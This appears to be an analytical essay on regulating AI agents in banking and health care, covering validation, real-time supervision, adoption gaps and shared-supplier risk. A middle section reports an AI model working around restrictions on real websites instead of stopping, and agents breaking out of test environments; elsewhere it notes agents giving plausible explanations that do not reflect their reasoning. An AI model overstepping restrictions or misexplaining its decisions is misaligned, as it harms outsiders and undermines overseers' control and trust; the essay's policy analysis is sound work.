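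*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes SR 11-7, the main US guidance for models in banking. Under this guidance, a bank rates how much damage a model could do, validates it before use, and then monitors it. For a credit-scoring formula, validators could check the data and the arithmetic, test the formula on old loans, and return every few months to see whether borrowers were still repaying as it predicted.

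This process suits agents poorly because the product in use can come to differ from the one the bank validated. The supplier may update the underlying model, and the agent may behave differently when given new information. Kurshan and colleagues argue that validating a system once and reviewing it periodically is no longer enough.

A hypothetical AI agent handles 2,000 disputed card payments a day, and the bank reviews it every 90 days. The agent will have made 180,000 decisions before its first review, so a fault that affects one decision in 200 would have produced 900 mistakes. The bank can probably reverse most of them by returning the money, but a customer who missed the rent because of a wrongly refused refund may already have paid a penalty.

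Banks have adopted generative AI despite the difficulty. Kurshan and colleagues cite 63 percent as the share of financial firms already using it, but that figure doesn't measure how many let it act alone.

### Supervising an agent after the fact

Reed and colleagues examined a similar problem in British financial regulation, which relies largely on reviewing what firms have already done. An investigator normally asks why a mistake happened and whether it will happen again. An agent built on a language model may give a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its decision, and it may act differently if given the same request again. The regulator can therefore learn little from one breach about the next one, or about similar agents at other firms.

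A bank that keeps the exact inputs to an AI agent can run the same case 10,000 times. If the agent sends money to the wrong account in 20 of those runs, the bank still won't know why, but it will know that the agent fails in about 1 run in 500 on such cases and can check whether a repair lowers the rate. This works only if the bank can still run the old version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. Regulators could require suppliers to keep old versions available for investigations.

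Reed and colleagues also find that firms have an incentive not to watch their agents carefully, because monitoring creates evidence that a firm knew about a fault, and without it the firm can plead ignorance. Regulators could reverse this incentive by penalising missing logs more heavily than mistakes that firms find and report themselves.

Their own solution is to supervise agents in real time. Reviewers would see logs and test results as agents run and might have the power to suspend a system. People can't read every log, so supervision would need software too. A 2026 review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority recommended that the regulator develop AI agents for this purpose. How well such supervision works would depend largely on whether the supervising software misses the same errors as the agents it watches, as with the supervisory AI in the federal heart-failure programme.

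### Agents at AI developers

AI developers run many agents themselves, often before anyone else can use the same models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, reported that the company's AI model, Claude, had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

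The people who ran those websites had not chosen to use an agent. Utah's licensing division had to sign the agreement for Doctronic's prescription pilot, but no comparable agency had to approve Anthropic's tests. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, as Reed and colleagues explain. But the Act covers AI in general, and the United States has no sector regulator that oversees AI developers as the FDA oversees device makers.

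The report is good evidence that agents can affect outsiders even when a company uses them only internally, but the risk is hard to judge from it because the number of incidents means little without the number of actions. Ten unwanted actions would be alarming among 1,000 but much less so among 10 million. California collects data on both crashes and miles driven from robotaxi companies. AI developers could similarly publish how many hours their agents spend with live internet access and how often the agents break a restriction.

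The episode also fits Gans's argument that some faults appear only in use. Anthropic could cut off access quickly because it controlled both the agents and their connection to the internet. A hospital that had reorganised its pharmacy around an agent would find it much harder to cut off the agent's access.

Incidents at AI developers may also slow adoption in other industries. In September 2026, Law360's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Healthcare Braces For Impact* reported that the health-care industry was "taking a beat" as agents broke out of their test environments. Such caution would show up in adoption figures as a lag in health care, although no health regulator ordered it.

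### Did health-care rules send agents to software?

The displacement of AI agents from health care to software could have come from engineers and investors who would have built clinical agents under easier rules but built software tools instead. Patients can't have caused it, because someone who needs a prescription can't use a coding agent in its place.

Some regulations probably slowed the spread of agents in finance and health care, but software would have had strong advantages even without them. A coding agent that changes a shop's sales tax program can run 500 automatic tests in a minute, see which ones fail, and try again. If a fault gets through, a programmer can often restore the previous version. An agent that changes a patient's dose may have to wait weeks for a blood test, and any kidney damage can be permanent. AI developers also employ many programmers, so they can test a coding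 agent on their own work and benefit from it immediately.

A correlation between light rules and early adoption can't show how much regulation itself slows adoption. Governments tend to regulate work in which mistakes are serious and hard to undo, and those risks discourage adoption with or without regulation. In Acemoglu and Lensman's multi-sector model, a planner would also delay adoption in such work.

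Finance permits a crude attempt. Imagine that its rules were as restrictive as health care's and its work as easy to automate as software. The 5.8-point gap between information and finance in April 2026 would then be the effect of regulation, and the 12-point gap between finance and health care the effect of the work itself:

(39.7 − 33.9) + (33.9 − 21.9) = 5.8 + 12.0 = 17.8 points

On those assumptions, regulation would explain about a third of the gap between software and health care, but neither assumption is true. Banks don't face premarket review of each model, so the estimate may understate the effect of regulation. Their work is also harder to check than code, which inflates the estimate. The figures also cover any use of AI, while premarket review probably matters most for agents that treat patients.

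Even a perfect estimate of how much the rules slowed health care would not prove that they displaced activity into software. If easier rules raised health care from 22 to 30 percent while software stayed at 40 percent, the old rules had only held back health care. If software instead fell to 38 percent, the old rules had also displaced some activity into software.

A better test would follow companies through a change in the rules, such as the FDA's eventual requirements for generative AI devices. Researchers could compare companies that build agents for both medicine and other industries with similar companies that have no medical business. They could count the engineers working on non-medical agents in each group for two years before the change and two years after it.

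If uncertainty about FDA requirements had been pushing engineers out of medicine, the first group should move some of them back once the requirements are clear, and its non-medical work should grow more slowly than the second group's. If it instead hires new people for clinical agents, there was little displacement. The researchers should count administrative health software separately, because companies waiting for the FDA may have moved engineers there without leaving health care. They would also need to start early, since companies may act on draft rules long before the final ones are issued.

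Until someone runs such a test, the likelier explanation is that agents spread first in software mainly because of the nature of the work. Health-care rules may have widened the gap, especially for clinical agents, but there is no good evidence that they account for a large share of the agents now working at AI developers.

### How the risk comes back

A hospital can ban agents from its wards and still run software that agents wrote. If a supplier's coding agent introduces a fault into an update for a scheduling program, every hospital that installs the update may get the fault, including those with the strictest policies on AI.

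When banks share an AI supplier, their systems are more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose ten banks each use a different AI system, and each system fails on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, all ten will practically never fail on the same day, but if the banks share one system with the same failure rate, all ten will fail together on 1 day in 100. Sharing doesn't change the average number of failures, but it leaves customers unable to turn to another bank when their own is down.

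Agents can also cause trouble while working normally. Reed and colleagues warn that trading agents built on similar models and data may all choose to sell at once, without the firms coordinating. They suggest judging an agent by whether it does at least as well as a person in the same situation. That is a sensible minimum for one decision, but it misses this danger because copies of one agent, unlike human employees, may all make the same mistake.

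Financial regulators have begun to oversee the suppliers that financial firms depend on. Since 2025 the British Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The company must then assess its own resilience every year and take part in tests of its response to incidents. Reed and colleagues expected the government to designate major AI providers by the end of 2026. They also warn that many suppliers are foreign and their governments may object, and that regulators may lack the expertise to understand what the suppliers tell them.

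Contracts are a simpler tool. British rules require financial firms to have contracts that oblige certain suppliers to disclose serious problems and let auditors and the regulator inspect their records. Outsourcing companies responded by offering special terms to financial customers. A small hospital could rarely win such terms alone, but if a health regulator required every hospital to get them, a supplier that refused would lose the whole hospital market.

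Regulated sectors also face AI risk from attackers, who don't need a licence or a validation team. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek. The US government counts both health care and financial services as critical infrastructure.

Rules that treat all AI agents alike can delay the ones that would defend against cyberattacks. An agent that searches a copy of a bank's network for weak passwords can do little harm to customers, so it shouldn't face the same months of review as an agent that approves mortgages. Defensive agents need limits once they can change live systems. If one disconnects a hospital server that it flags as possibly infected with malware, nurses may lose access to medication records. A hospital could let the agent act alone on test machines and ordinary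 office computers, but require a person to approve any step that would interrupt care.
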